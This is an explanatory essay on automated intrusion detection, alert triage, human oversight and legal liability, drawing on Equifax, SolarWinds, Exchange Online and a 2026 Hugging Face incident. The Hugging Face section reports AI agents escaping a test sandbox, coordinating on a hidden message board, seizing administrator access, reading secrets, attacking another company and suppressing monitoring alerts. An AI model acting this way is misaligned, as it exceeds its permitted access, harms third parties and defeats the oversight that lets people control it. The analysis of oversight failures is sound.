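# When automated intrusion detection fails without human oversight: who is responsible

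## How automated intrusion detection works and where intrusions are lost

An intrusion detection system is software that monitors a network or its computers for signs of unauthorised activity and raises an alert when it finds them. The idea goes back to a 1980 technical report in which James P. Anderson proposed catching impostors by searching a computer's records for use at unusual hours or in unusual amounts. In *Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems*, a bulletin of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Radack (2007) described such software as essential for nearly every organisation. More recently, organisations have added AI that sorts the alerts and sometimes closes them without human review.

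Intrusion detection software sometimes misses an intruder, and sometimes it raises an alert that nobody answers. If a properly supervised person would have caught the intruder, responsibility may lie with the operating organisation, which runs the network and chose the detection system. It may also lie with an outside monitor, a company paid to watch other organisations' alerts, or with the supplier that makes or sells the product. Much depends on the point at which the intrusion got through, so this section starts with the route an alert takes.

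### One intrusion, from sensor to containment

At 03:42 on 10 November 2021, an attacker connected to a database server at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications, a research computing centre at the University of Illinois. One of the database's user accounts had no password. In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues reconstructed the next few hours from the centre's incident report and alert records.

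Detection starts with sensors, which read the traffic at some point in a network, and agents, which are programs running on individual computers. Monitoring by agents is usually called endpoint detection, and the agents can often cut their computer off from the network. Radack advises most organisations to combine network and host systems, because each detects events that the other cannot. In the Illinois case, the relevant sensor was Zeek, a widely used network monitor, which raised no alert when the attacker got in.

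Two minutes later the attacker downloaded three files to the server and used it to scan 250 outside machines within five seconds. The scan matched a rule, and the first alert went out at 03:44. Over the next three and a half hours the server set off 1,100 alerts, while an average machine on that network sets off 0.14 in four hours.

These alerts usually go to a central log platform called a SIEM (security information and event management). It gathers records from across the organisation, compares them with rules and a baseline of normal activity, and displays the results. A team called the security operations centre monitors the alerts and responds to them. At Illinois, this team had nine members.

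Analysts first triage alerts, deciding which to dismiss, which to investigate and which to treat as urgent. Larger teams divide the work into tiers. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) describes tier 1 analysts making the initial sort, tier 2 investigating, and tier 3 hunting for intruders and doing forensic work. Escalation means moving an alert up to someone with the authority and duty to act on it. An alert that tier 1 closes may get no further review, so the most junior analyst, or a program doing that analyst's job, often makes the final decision.

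The last step is containment. At Illinois, an automatic blocking system stopped the attacker's scans of other machines inside the network before 04:00, but the compromised server stayed online until 07:11, when an analyst recognised the incident and blocked all traffic to and from it.

Automation could have gone further. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025), government guidance for security staff, describes products that follow a prepared playbook to quarantine a machine, block its traffic or revoke a user's credentials. It warns that a badly configured product may mistake ordinary behaviour for an attack and interrupt the organisation's own services, and it advises against using these products without an experienced security team. Leaving these actions to a person is therefore defensible, provided that someone is available to take them.

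### How the software recognises an intruder

Signature detection compares activity with stored descriptions of known attacks, such as a sequence of bytes or a telltale command. The Illinois scanning rule worked similarly, since someone had decided in advance what suspicious scanning looks like. Signatures are easy to explain and quick to check, but they can't detect an attack that nobody has described yet, and they may miss a known attack that has been slightly changed. A looser description catches more variants but also flags more innocent activity.

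Anomaly detection software builds a baseline of normal behaviour for a user, a machine or a network and flags departures from it. It can detect new kinds of attack, but it does badly against intruders who behave like employees, as many do. Yang and colleagues examined 227 successful attacks on the Illinois centre over twenty years and found that attackers most often got in with the credentials of valid accounts. Attackers who then use the organisation's own administrative tools leave little unusual activity for the software to flag.

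Trained classifiers are mostly used after detection, to filter or rank the alerts that other software has raised. A common method, according to Ndichu and colleagues, is to train a model on analysts' past triage decisions. For each alert, the model receives the type, source, time and severity, along with facts such as how important the affected machine is. It then passes the alert on or suppresses it. Engineers decide what share of real attacks they are willing to miss, typically under 2% in working systems, and set the threshold to suppress as many alerts as that limit allows. This choice is legally relevant because people have accepted in advance that software will discard a few real warnings unread. The models also become less accurate as attacks and business habits change, and they cannot restore an alert that the detector never raised.

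Language models now do part of the analyst's work. In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) tested agents that start from a single alert, search the log platform for related activity, read the results, and then dismiss or escalate the alert. Unlike a classifier, such an agent can choose what to look up next and write out its reasons for an analyst to check. But it has only the records that its own searches return.

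Across five common designs, agents were much more likely to dismiss a real attack when their searches came back empty, although an empty result may only mean that the agent searched in the wrong place. Four of the five designs retrieved fewer records before dismissing an alert than before escalating one, even though dismissal ends the investigation and so should require more evidence. One design had the agent review its own decisions, which corrected 16 wrong decisions but spoiled 79 right ones. All five missed at least 40% of the attack alerts. A sixth design by the same researchers, which used a separate agent to challenge each proposed decision and another to judge it, missed 3% with the same underlying model. People choose the design, and their choice can greatly affect how many attacks are missed.

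When a classifier or an agent dismisses an alert and no person looks at it, the practice is auto-closing.

### Misses, false alarms and the base rate

A detector can be right in two ways and wrong in two ways.

| | The system raises an alert | The system raises no alert |
|---|---|---|
| **An attack is under way** | Correct alert (true positive) | Miss (false negative) |
| **The activity is harmless** | False alarm (false positive) | Correct silence (true negative) |

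A correct alert turns into a miss if an analyst or a program then wrongly dismisses it, since the intruder carries on either way.

For *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic questioned people who work in security operations centres and found that most of the supposed false positives there were "benign triggers", where the rule fires correctly but the activity has a legitimate explanation. For example, a rule might flag a weak encryption key on a machine that the organisation has already disconnected from the public network and is about to retire. The alert doesn't include that context, so whoever closes it needs to know the organisation, which an outside monitor or software may not.

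False alarms outnumber correct alerts for a reason that has little to do with bad engineering. Suppose a system checks 1,000,000 events a day, of which 20 are malicious. The detector catches 99% of the malicious events and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the rest. It therefore raises 19.8 correct alerts and, from the other 999,980 events, almost exactly 1,000 false ones. Of some 1,020 alerts about 1,000 are false, and the chance that any given alert is real comes to

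19.8 ÷ (19.8 + 999.98) ≈ 1.9%.

In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) argues that people tend to judge an alarm by the detector's accuracy and forget the base rate, which is how often the thing it looks for occurs. He imagined a small site with a few dozen users that writes a million log records a day and has two attempted intrusions, each of which leaves traces in ten records.

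Even if the detector caught every malicious event, the share of alerts that are real would rise only from 1.94% to 1.96%. Cutting the false alarm rate raises that share much more. At a false alarm rate of 0.01%, about one alert in six is real, and at 0.001%, about two in three are. Axelsson doubted that even detectors built on known attack patterns could reach a 0.001% false alarm rate while still catching at least half of the attacks.

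If related records are grouped together, Axelsson's site at the 0.1% rate has roughly 100 false alarms a day and two real ones. One diligent person could perhaps look at all 102, but Axelsson thought that by then "no-one will bother to care when the alarm goes off". This was an opinion he had not measured, but it separates two problems. A team may have too little time to check its alerts, or it may have the time but have learned from experience that checking is pointless, and hiring more analysts only fixes the shortage of time.

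Real figures are more lopsided than his example. Between December 2020 and July 2022, the Illinois centre recorded 14.4 million network alerts, and Yang and colleagues could link only 1,114 of them, about 0.01%, to successful attacks. Nearly half of all alerts were benign triggers, and more than a quarter came from failed attacks. The database intrusion produced 1,101 alerts, so it probably accounts for almost all of the 1,114. Automatic blocking dealt with about 45% of all alerts, which left almost 14,000 a day for a team of nine. These figures come from one open research network, and a bank's would differ, but no plausible adjustment would let nine people read every alert.

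### Four places where an intrusion is lost

An intrusion can go unnoticed because no working sensor covers it, as happened at Equifax, the US credit reporting company. Equifax had installed a device to inspect network traffic for signs of attack, but the device could not read encrypted traffic without a valid digital certificate, and its certificate had expired. According to *Data Protection*, a 2018 report by the US Government Accountability Office, attackers began taking data on 13 May 2017 and continued for about 76 days, running some 9,000 database queries. On 29 July an administrator making routine checks found the fault and renewed the certificate. Once inspection restarted, the administrator recognised signs of an intrusion.

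Official accounts disagree about how long the certificate had been expired. GAO put the expiry about ten months before the breach. The House Oversight Committee's *Committee Releases Report Revealing New Information on Equifax Data Breach* (2018) gives 19 months without renewal, and adds that Equifax had let more than 300 certificates lapse, including 79 for monitoring critical parts of its business. Either way, the device had stopped reading encrypted traffic well before the attackers arrived. Closer attention to alerts would not have helped, because the device could not raise alerts about traffic it did not inspect. Equifax lacked someone to check that the device worked, which is normally the responsibility of the operating organisation or of whichever contractor agreed to maintain the equipment.

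In other cases, the sensor works but no alert follows because the activity matches no signature and stays close enough to the baseline, as in the first two minutes of the Illinois intrusion. Of 11 successful attacks there between 2018 and 2022, four were undetectable from the network alerts. Alerts from individual computers might have caught some of them, but the researchers had no access to those. A person assigned to read alerts would not have helped in these cases either. Any fault lies with whoever wrote the rules, set their sensitivity or decided which records to collect, so these are the cases where it is easiest to argue that a supplier contributed to the failure.

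Some intrusions are lost because a person or program dismisses an alert, closes it automatically, or ranks it too low. Ndichu and colleagues report that analysts who face a constant stream of worthless alerts fall back on blanket suppression rules and skim by severity score. Missing an alert that looks damning afterwards was not always a blunder at the time. A month before the break-in, the same attacker scanned the Illinois network on five separate days and set off five alerts, which were too faint to stand out among millions. But at this stage the evidence existed, and a competent person who investigated the alert might have understood it. Most of the argument about human oversight of security AI concerns this kind of loss.

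Finally, the system may raise an alert and rank it properly, but nobody responds. This can happen because nobody is on shift, because the person who sees the alert has no authority to disconnect a server, or because everyone assumes that a colleague is handling it. At Illinois, nearly three and a half hours passed between the first alert and the block. More of the centre's attacks began outside working hours than within them, but most discoveries came during the working day, with a peak between eight and ten in the morning. The team works around the clock, with fewer people at night. In the table above, an unanswered alert of this kind counts as a success because the detector worked correctly. The remaining questions are about staffing, escalation and, where an outside monitor is involved, who had promised to telephone whom.

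### Negligence claims and regulatory penalties

In common-law countries such as the United States, Britain and Australia, people who lose money through a failure of this kind will often sue in negligence, and they must prove four things. The first is duty, which means that the defendant owed them an obligation to take care. The second is breach, which means that the defendant was less careful than the law expects a reasonable person or firm to be in the circumstances (the standard of care). The third is causation, which requires at least that the harm would not have happened without the breach (but-for causation), and is often the hardest to prove when an alert went unread. The fourth is damage, a loss of a kind that the law compensates. The claim fails if any of the four is missing. For example, three hundred lapsed certificates are strong evidence of breach, but they do not by themselves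 show what a particular customer lost.

A regulator enforces a duty set by statute or rule. Unlike a civil claimant, it can often succeed by showing that the organisation's precautions were inadequate, without tracing any one person's loss to them. Officials of the US Federal Trade Commission told GAO that failing to protect consumer data properly can count as an unfair or deceptive practice, and the commission considers, among other factors, whether a company's security measures are in proportion to its size. A fine generally goes to the state, while damages in a civil claim go to the claimant. An organisation can face both kinds of action. The US Fair Credit Reporting Act, which governs companies like Equifax, provides for both agency enforcement and private suits. In Britain, the data protection regulator fined Equifax £500,000 over the 2017 breach under a 1998 data protection law, Tech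 Monitor reported.

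## Hugging Face, July 2026: AI flagged the intrusion and no one was paged

Hugging Face runs an online platform where people share AI models and datasets. On Saturday 11 July 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, got into Hugging Face's production systems and stayed until Monday. OpenAI had been testing how well its models could attack software, but no human had told them to attack another company. Hundreds of the agents escaped the test environment and went looking for the answers to the test, which they guessed Hugging Face might hold.

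Both companies' intrusion-monitoring software raised alerts. Hugging Face's software did not page the staff on duty. OpenAI's alerts reached people, who investigated two of them in the weeks before the attack and then let testing continue.

### The alert at Hugging Face

Hugging Face uses a language model to triage its security records. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on Thursday 16 July, credits this system with finding the intruders: "it was the correlation of those signals that flagged the compromise". Correlation here means connecting events that look harmless on their own. For example, an odd request on one server and an unusual login on another may each seem innocent until someone notices that they came from the same place.

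The company said little in that statement about how quickly its staff responded. On 27 July it published a much longer account, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*. Hatagale summarised the relevant passage in *Inside the HuggingFace AI Agent Intrusion (Part 2)*, written for the security-testing firm SecureLayer7. According to this summary, the software combined records from running systems and the central log platform into a coherent picture of an attack, but then failed to raise the alert's criticality and page the on-call team. Hatagale calls this "an escalation bug, not a blind spot" and says it cost the company response time.

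noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary by a technology firm, gives a different reading of the same document. In this version several layers of security software produced signals, but nothing connected them into a single picture while the attack was under way. The disagreement matters for anyone asking what a person could have done. If Hatagale is right, a responder woken on Saturday would have received something close to a diagnosis. If noze is right, the responder would have received a few unconnected warnings and had to work out the rest. Hugging Face's statement of 16 July fits Hatagale's version better, since it credits correlation with the discovery, although the software may have made the connection late. The two summaries agree that the software rated the alert too low.

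Hugging Face does not appear to have published the length of the delay, and none of these accounts gives the time of the alert. According to OpenAI's records, the first confirmed leak from a Hugging Face server occurred at 04:38 UTC on Saturday. The last recorded action came at 14:14 UTC on Monday, according to noze, after the security team had cut off network access. The agents were therefore inside for about 57 and a half hours, and the delay was some part of that time. On Thursday, Hugging Face said that it had detected the intrusion "earlier this week", which suggests that its staff first understood what was happening on Monday.

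The company has since changed its detection and alerting so that a high-severity signal "pages a responder in minutes, any day of the week". The change covers weekends, but it only helps if the software rates the alert as severe, which it failed to do in July. Hugging Face did not explain how it had changed the ratings. Lowering the threshold for a severe rating would catch more attacks like this one, but since most alerts are false alarms, it would also wake people unnecessarily much more often.

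### The alerts at OpenAI

OpenAI ran its tests in a sandbox meant to keep the agents off the internet, and had switched off some of the models' safeguards to measure their full ability. In an August technical report, OpenAI disclosed a series of warnings that came before the attack.

The agents shared a server from which they could fetch software packages, and in May they began leaving notes for one another on it. Around 26 May an internal team saw an agent using the server this way, and also saw agents accessing the internet against the rules. The report records no response.

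On 27 June a security monitoring tool raised an alert about agents scanning the research network. Responders traced the activity to a hacking test and worked out that the agents were using the server as a message board and as a way to reach other machines. The on-call staff then advised that there was no need to stop the run.

Late on 4 July, the agents' activity overloaded the server and it stopped working. After another alert the next day, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of it. They took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the weaknesses they had found. OpenAI restarted its hacking tests on 7 July. By 00:06 UTC on 8 July, agents were back on the internet, and they soon built a new message board.

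OpenAI says that when it made these repairs, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know about the message board or understand its significance. Its own responders had identified the board more than a week earlier, but their finding had not reached the people who decided whether testing should resume. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, later found that about 1,200 agents had used the board to send more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them went on to join the attack, according to Willison, a programmer who followed the case on his weblog.

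On 16 July, Hugging Face announced that an AI agent system of unknown origin had attacked it. OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a customer worried about its own data.

The alert that began OpenAI's response arrived on Sunday 19 July at 12:03 UTC, six days after Hugging Face had cut off the agents. It concerned unusual identity-related requests on OpenAI's own network, where the agents' activity had played no part in the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI writes that it stopped the tests "shortly after investigating the initial alert". According to its chronology, responders began stopping them at 17:37, about five and a half hours after the alert. In the meantime, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool's sensors, and took full control of one of the underlying machines.

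On 20 July OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored with another company, and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials during its own response, and had also come across the name of OpenAI's server while investigating. OpenAI made the connection public the next day.

### California's complaint

On 16 November 2026 Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, Bonta argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous but tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. He alleges that the company had assured the public that it ran such tests "under strict control and with constant oversight", and that in the weeks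 before the attack it "ignored or missed signs" that its agents had escaped and were misusing other companies' resources. He also accuses OpenAI of breaking its internal policies. No court has yet tested these allegations.

OpenAI's own report supports much of what Bonta alleges about the warning signs, though "ignored or missed" is a loose description of them. The company may have missed the significance of what its team saw in May. On 27 June, however, its staff read the alert, investigated it, understood a good part of it and decided to carry on. This could help OpenAI, because its staff look more careful than if they had never opened the alert. But it also shows that people in the company knew agents were using the network in unintended ways, which could hurt OpenAI.

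The complaint and the report differ on how OpenAI found out. Bonta writes that OpenAI claims it learned of its loss of control only days later, after Hugging Face told it about the attack. OpenAI says its own monitoring tool revealed the unexpected behaviour on 19 July, and its staff contacted Hugging Face the next day with credentials they had found themselves. Willison, drawing on OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference, also writes that OpenAI learned it was responsible when it asked for the credentials to be revoked and heard that they already had been.

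These accounts can be partly reconciled, since OpenAI learned from its own alert that agents were misbehaving on its network, and Hugging Face's answer helped it establish that they had attacked another company. But neither 19 July nor 20 July is a convincing date for when OpenAI first knew it had a control problem, because its responders had found agents with unauthorised administrator access to a company server on 5 July, six days before the first leak at Hugging Face.

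Bonta sued under California's Unfair Competition Law and for public nuisance. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and public nuisance covers interference with rights shared by a community or a large number of people. He did not sue for negligence, so the court can decide the case without ruling on whether OpenAI owed Hugging Face a duty of care, or whether a more careful reading of the June alert would have prevented the intrusion. The deception claim depends heavily on what OpenAI told the public. It would be harder to bring against a company that had run the same tests and handled the same alerts in the same way but had never advertised its oversight.

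The state wants orders to end the alleged practices, and the return of improperly obtained money and any profits from those practices. It also wants civil penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. The penalties would be small for OpenAI unless the court counts a very large number of violations, so the orders may matter more. Hugging Face is not a party to the case.

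The complaint also covers more than the July attack. Bonta's office announced an investigation in September and served a subpoena on 30 September. Xinhua, citing the complaint, reports that OpenAI then acknowledged more than 80 incidents in which it had lost control of agents during testing, though it had publicly disclosed only 27. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) quotes the state's accusation that OpenAI "thwarted" the investigation by refusing to give details of all the incidents it knew about. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta also cites OpenAI's disclosure in early October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off. Even a diligent person watching for alerts may not receive any if the monitored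 agents can suppress them.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that the lawsuit appears to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. He said that since July OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that depart from their instructions, and that it had cooperated constructively with the attorney general's office. His reply is mostly about what OpenAI did after the attack and does not address the decision of 27 June or what the company had promised about oversight, although OpenAI may address both in court. By early December 2026, no later filing in the case had appeared in the news.

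Pennsylvania's attorney general joined a coalition of 15 states demanding transparency from OpenAI (Pennsylvania Attorney General, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). Security chiefs who reviewed the incident for the Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026) listed liability among the questions the incident left unresolved.

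### What a supervised person would have changed

How much a page would have helped Hugging Face depends on when it would have gone out. The table shows how far the agents had got at various points over the weekend, using times from OpenAI's report and from noze.

| Time (UTC) | What the agents had obtained |
|---|---|
| Saturday 11 July, 04:38 | Confidential settings from a production server, including credentials |
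| Saturday, 16:07 | The ability to run their own commands on a production server |
| Saturday, 22:43 | Administrator access to several groups of servers |
| Sunday 12 July, 16:18 | Credentials for production databases, the staff messaging system and dozens of outside services |
| Monday 13 July, 00:50 | Copies of private source code |
| Monday, 14:14 | Last recorded action, after the security team cut off network access |

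Even a very fast responder probably could not have protected the first credentials, because agents had shared them on the message board by 05:04 on Saturday, 26 minutes after the leak. But the agents took another eleven hours to run their first command. A responder who cut off their access on Saturday afternoon could have prevented most of the later theft, including that of the source code. If the software only recognised the attack on Monday morning, a prompt page would have prevented very little of it. Proving that the missing page caused a particular loss would therefore require the time of the alert.

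The responder could have cut off the network without understanding the whole attack. That step requires good reason to believe that an attack is under way, and the authority to interrupt a service that customers are using. Hugging Face later recovered about 17,600 actions by the attacking agents, 7,677 of them from Saturday alone, too many for anyone to read overnight. The company used AI agents to reconstruct the events in hours instead of the usual days. It lost some time because the commercial models it tried first refused to handle real attack code, so it switched to an open-weight model (one that anyone can download) on its own machines. In its technical timeline, quoted by Willison (2026), in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, Hugging Face counts "the volume of evidence defenders must interpret" among the things that AI attackers increase.

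On the published facts, Hugging Face, as the operating organisation, is responsible for the failure to page anyone. It describes the detection system as its own, and the accounts mention no outside monitor that should have telephoned and no supplier whose product failed. The consequences were fairly contained. The agents reached five datasets holding answers to hacking tests, noze reports, and Hugging Face found no damage to the models and datasets that its customers use. But the recovery took considerable work, as Hugging Face rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean copies, according to SANS's *SEC536*, a training course for security testers.

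OpenAI is a harder case because responders did investigate all three of its alerts, which arrived at weekends, on 27 June, 5 July and 19 July. A shortage of staff might explain some of the five and a half hours on 19 July, but it does not explain the decision on 27 June to let the run continue. Another analyst with the same instructions could easily have made the same choice. The staff were running a hacking test, so they expected to see hacking, and a scan of the network might have looked like a test going well.

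It is also uncertain how much a different decision on 27 June would have achieved, because the attack on Hugging Face came from later runs and the agents used a weakness that responders had not yet found. An earlier stop might still have helped indirectly. OpenAI notes that the agents which built the second message board had been trained while the first was available, so every extra week gave the models more practice using it.

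The decision to resume testing on 7 July is much more closely connected to the harm. By then OpenAI knew that agents had taken over a server, and its responders knew about the message board. If the responders had told someone senior enough to delay research what they had found, that person could have connected the two facts and kept the tests off until OpenAI understood how the agents were cooperating. The runs that reached Hugging Face would then not have started when they did.

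OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some of the early signals could have prompted it to respond sooner. It also says that the monitoring it has since installed, which uses software to read the models' written reasoning, would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, but OpenAI made the estimate after learning what to look for. A page also would not have helped if the person who received it had let the run continue, as the on-call staff did in June.

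OpenAI's new rules deal with that problem more directly. The most severe alerts now page staff at any hour. If the teams cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that an alert is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. On 19 July, a pause half an hour after the alert would have come two hours before the agents read the 956 secrets. OpenAI is also working on a system to end tests automatically when nobody answers, and on a list of behaviours that staff must escalate. Pausing a test is now the default when staff are unsure, whereas they previously needed a reason to stop one. That default is easier to accept for a research test than for a platform like Hugging Face, where a mistaken shutdown would cut off paying customers.

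## SolarWinds and Exchange Online: intrusions that people noticed first

At Hugging Face, software recognised an intrusion, but the staff heard about it late. In two earlier spying campaigns, people following up automated alerts found intrusions that had gone unnoticed. In 2020, Russia's foreign intelligence service got into US government agencies and large companies through an update to software made by SolarWinds. In 2023, hackers linked to China read the email of senior US officials on Microsoft's servers. Detection products missed the first campaign for months, and Microsoft missed the second, until people in other organisations looked into something slightly odd.

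### The second phone at FireEye

SolarWinds is a Texas company whose Orion software helps organisations monitor and manage their networks. Attackers were inside SolarWinds' network as early as January 2019, according to GAO's *Federal Response to SolarWinds and Microsoft Exchange Incidents* (2022). They hid a back door, a secret way into machines running the software, in a genuine Orion update. About 18,000 customers downloaded it between March and June 2020, WIRED reports. The attackers then chose a small share of these customers to spy on, including federal agencies and about 100 other organisations.

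One of the victims was FireEye, a security firm that other companies hire to investigate break-ins. Mandia (2021) told Congress in *Prepared Statement of Kevin Mandia, CEO of FireEye, Inc* how his staff discovered the intrusion. In late November 2020, an alert showed that an employee's account had registered a second phone to receive login codes. Employees often do this when a popular new phone comes out, so the alert had an obvious innocent explanation, but the staff checked and found that the employee had not registered a new phone.

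FireEye now knew it had an intruder, but not how the intruder had got in. More than 100 employees worked on the case almost around the clock for several weeks. After exhausting nearly every other lead, they took apart the whole SolarWinds platform to see what its code did, and found the back door. FireEye told SolarWinds on 12 December and published instructions for detecting the attack the next day.

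Any organisation with an analyst available could have checked the phone, but very few could have traced the intruder back to SolarWinds, as FireEye did, because that took a firm that specialises in investigating intrusions. Even FireEye was late, as the attackers had been in its network for "several months", Mandia told senators, according to Urgent Communications' *SolarWinds attackers lurked for ‘several months’ in FireEye’s network*. They were active for only a few hours at a time, and they stole tools that FireEye uses to test its customers' security.

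### Why EINSTEIN missed the back door

The US government had its own detection system, EINSTEIN, which FedScoop reported as a $6 billion program. It examines traffic between federal networks and the internet. CISA (2021), which runs EINSTEIN and helps defend civilian federal networks, explained in a letter to Senator Ron Wyden that the system looks for known signs of attack, and nobody had yet identified any for the SolarWinds intrusion.

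CISA's machine-learning tool, which was meant to find suspicious traffic without relying on signatures, also missed the attack, as did similar commercial products. CISA knew of no agency or company whose anomaly detection would have caught it. EINSTEIN became useful only after investigators had worked out what to look for. CISA then used EINSTEIN's traffic records to find agencies that might be compromised.

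Brandon Wales, CISA's acting director, told a Senate hearing that no intrusion detection system anywhere had detected the threat, and that FireEye had found it without one (Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, *At HSGAC Hearing, Portman Presses Witnesses*). Wales seems to have meant systems that inspect network traffic. But the alert about the phone was also an automated warning of possible unauthorised access, and without it FireEye's staff might have had no reason to investigate.

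EINSTEIN raised no alerts about the back door, so assigning more people to read its alerts would have achieved little. The system could not scan cloud services. More than 90% of federal traffic was encrypted, Wales said, and for that traffic EINSTEIN could identify only the source and destination.

CISA agreed with Wyden that a much simpler precaution, a firewall blocking all outgoing connections to the internet, would have neutralised the malware, and it had seen this happen on some victims' networks. It added that some agencies may need those connections. Where the firewall did stop the attack, no analyst had to notice anything. Human judgement still helped, because someone had decided beforehand what the server should be allowed to do.

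### The State Department's own rule

Exchange Online is the email service that Microsoft runs on its own servers for organisations. In May and June 2023, a group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 used a stolen Microsoft signing key to forge tokens, the digital passes that show a user has logged in. The fullest account is the *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US panel of officials and outside experts that investigated major incidents. The board counted 22 organisations and 503 related personal accounts among the victims, who included the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, and the ambassador to China, Nicholas Burns. The attackers downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

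The State Department was the first to notice the Exchange Online intrusion. Its security operations centre saw anomalies on 15 June, and the next day an analyst saw several alerts from a detection rule that the team had written and named Big Yellow Taxi. The rule used the MailItemsAccessed log, which records access to mailboxes. The team had drawn on three years' experience of odd mailbox activity to work out which applications normally opened the department's mail, so that its rules could flag anything else.

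The alerts did not look especially alarming, because the activity could have been normal and the rule had raised false alarms before. The team rated the event as moderate, but it contacted Microsoft the same day, a Friday, and investigated through a holiday weekend. By 19 June it had established that the attackers had accessed six accounts. The analysts also recognised that the people targeted were supporting the secretary of state's coming trip to Beijing, which helped them focus the investigation. A general detection product is unlikely to have information about whose travel plans would interest a foreign government.

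Microsoft first assumed that the attackers had stolen passwords or broken into users' devices. It discovered the forged tokens on 26 June, ten days after the State Department's call.

The Commerce Department used the same email service but did not notice the intrusion. The attackers first accessed its data on 6 June, and the department found out when Microsoft told it on 23 June. The State Department told the FBI that the access to its mailboxes had begun on 13 June, only two days before its team saw the anomalies.

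Much of the difference was due to the MailItemsAccessed log, which Microsoft provided only with a premium service that State had bought and Commerce had not. After the discovery, Microsoft switched the log on for Commerce but could not supply past entries because it had never collected them. CISA later imitated the attack and concluded that the attackers could not have avoided leaving traces in that log. If Commerce had bought the service and written a rule like State's, it would probably have received an alert too.

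That would have required skilled staff as well as money. The Board heard that few organisations analysed the log in detail, and that smaller ones would struggle to do so. Federal agencies had trouble keeping even the records the government required. GAO found that, as of August 2023, only three of 23 agencies had reached the advanced level for logging, while 17 ranked as "not effective". Agencies said a lack of staff was one of the obstacles to preparing for incidents.

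In a negligence claim over an intrusion like the one at Commerce, the claimant would therefore have to show that the organisation should have bought the log and employed someone able to turn it into alerts, not just that a careful analyst would have acted on an alert.

### Teams that missed the same attacks

Both discoveries depended on an automated signal and on people who were free to pursue it. Those people had time to check a warning that was probably harmless, and they knew enough about their organisation to tell whether it was. They could start a large investigation or call in Microsoft without first proving that an attack had happened.

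But FireEye and the State Department are well known because they noticed the intrusions. Many other capable teams missed the same attacks. Pixel Envy's *Inside the SolarWinds Breach*, which quotes a WIRED investigation, lists Intel, Cisco, Palo Alto Networks and the Department of Defense among the organisations that had infected software and did not yet know it. Several of these companies sell security products.

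In May 2020 the Justice Department saw unusual traffic leaving a server that ran Orion. It brought in Microsoft and Mandiant, the investigations business of FireEye, which later exposed the campaign. Nobody recognised what the traffic meant, according to Schneier on Security's *SolarWinds Detected Six Months Earlier* (2023). Mandiant told WIRED that its own network became infected on 28 July, around the time it was helping the Justice Department.

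Volexity, another security firm, expelled the same hackers from a think tank's network, but they soon returned through a back door they had planted three years earlier. "We shut down one door, and they quickly went to the other," Volexity's Steven Adair says in Longreads' *The Untold Story of the Boldest Supply Chain Hack Ever* (2023).

The Justice Department probably lacked context, since one strange server looks like a local problem until someone learns that other organisations have one too. The department had a warning sign and some of the best investigators available, so a lack of skill or authority does not explain these failures.

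The selection of cases is also biased against software. When a firewall blocks a back door, there is no dramatic discovery to write about, so people's successes are easier to remember than a machine's. The two cases show that people can catch what software misses, but not how often. Measuring that would take controlled comparisons of people and AI on the same attacks.

The failures also matter for the standard of care, because FireEye is far from typical. An ordinary company that missed the SolarWinds back door could point out that Cisco and the Department of Defense missed it too. It would have a harder time defending a decision to close an alert about an unfamiliar phone without asking the employee, because asking takes almost no effort.

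### Who answered for the two intrusions

The Cyber Safety Review Board blamed Microsoft for the Exchange Online intrusion, which it found "was preventable and should never have occurred". One reason was that Microsoft had failed to detect the theft of its key and had relied on a customer to notice. Microsoft had stopped replacing old signing keys by hand in 2021, after a major outage, and had no automated alert to warn staff that a key was too old. The Board also thought Microsoft could probably have stopped or detected the attack itself with software that spotted tokens its own systems would not have produced.

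These criticisms mostly concern missing automation and managers who had not made security a priority. The Board did not find that Microsoft's analysts had ignored an alert. It recommended that cloud providers give customers a minimum standard of logging at no extra charge. On that view, the supplier was more responsible than the customer for the missing records at Commerce.

The Board could only investigate and make recommendations, so Microsoft paid no fine because of the report. The Board urged Microsoft's chief executive to publish a plan for reform and hold senior officers accountable for carrying it out. In April 2024, Board member Joyce (2024) wrote in *Cyber Safety Review Board* that he had seen Microsoft make a significant effort to improve its basic security.

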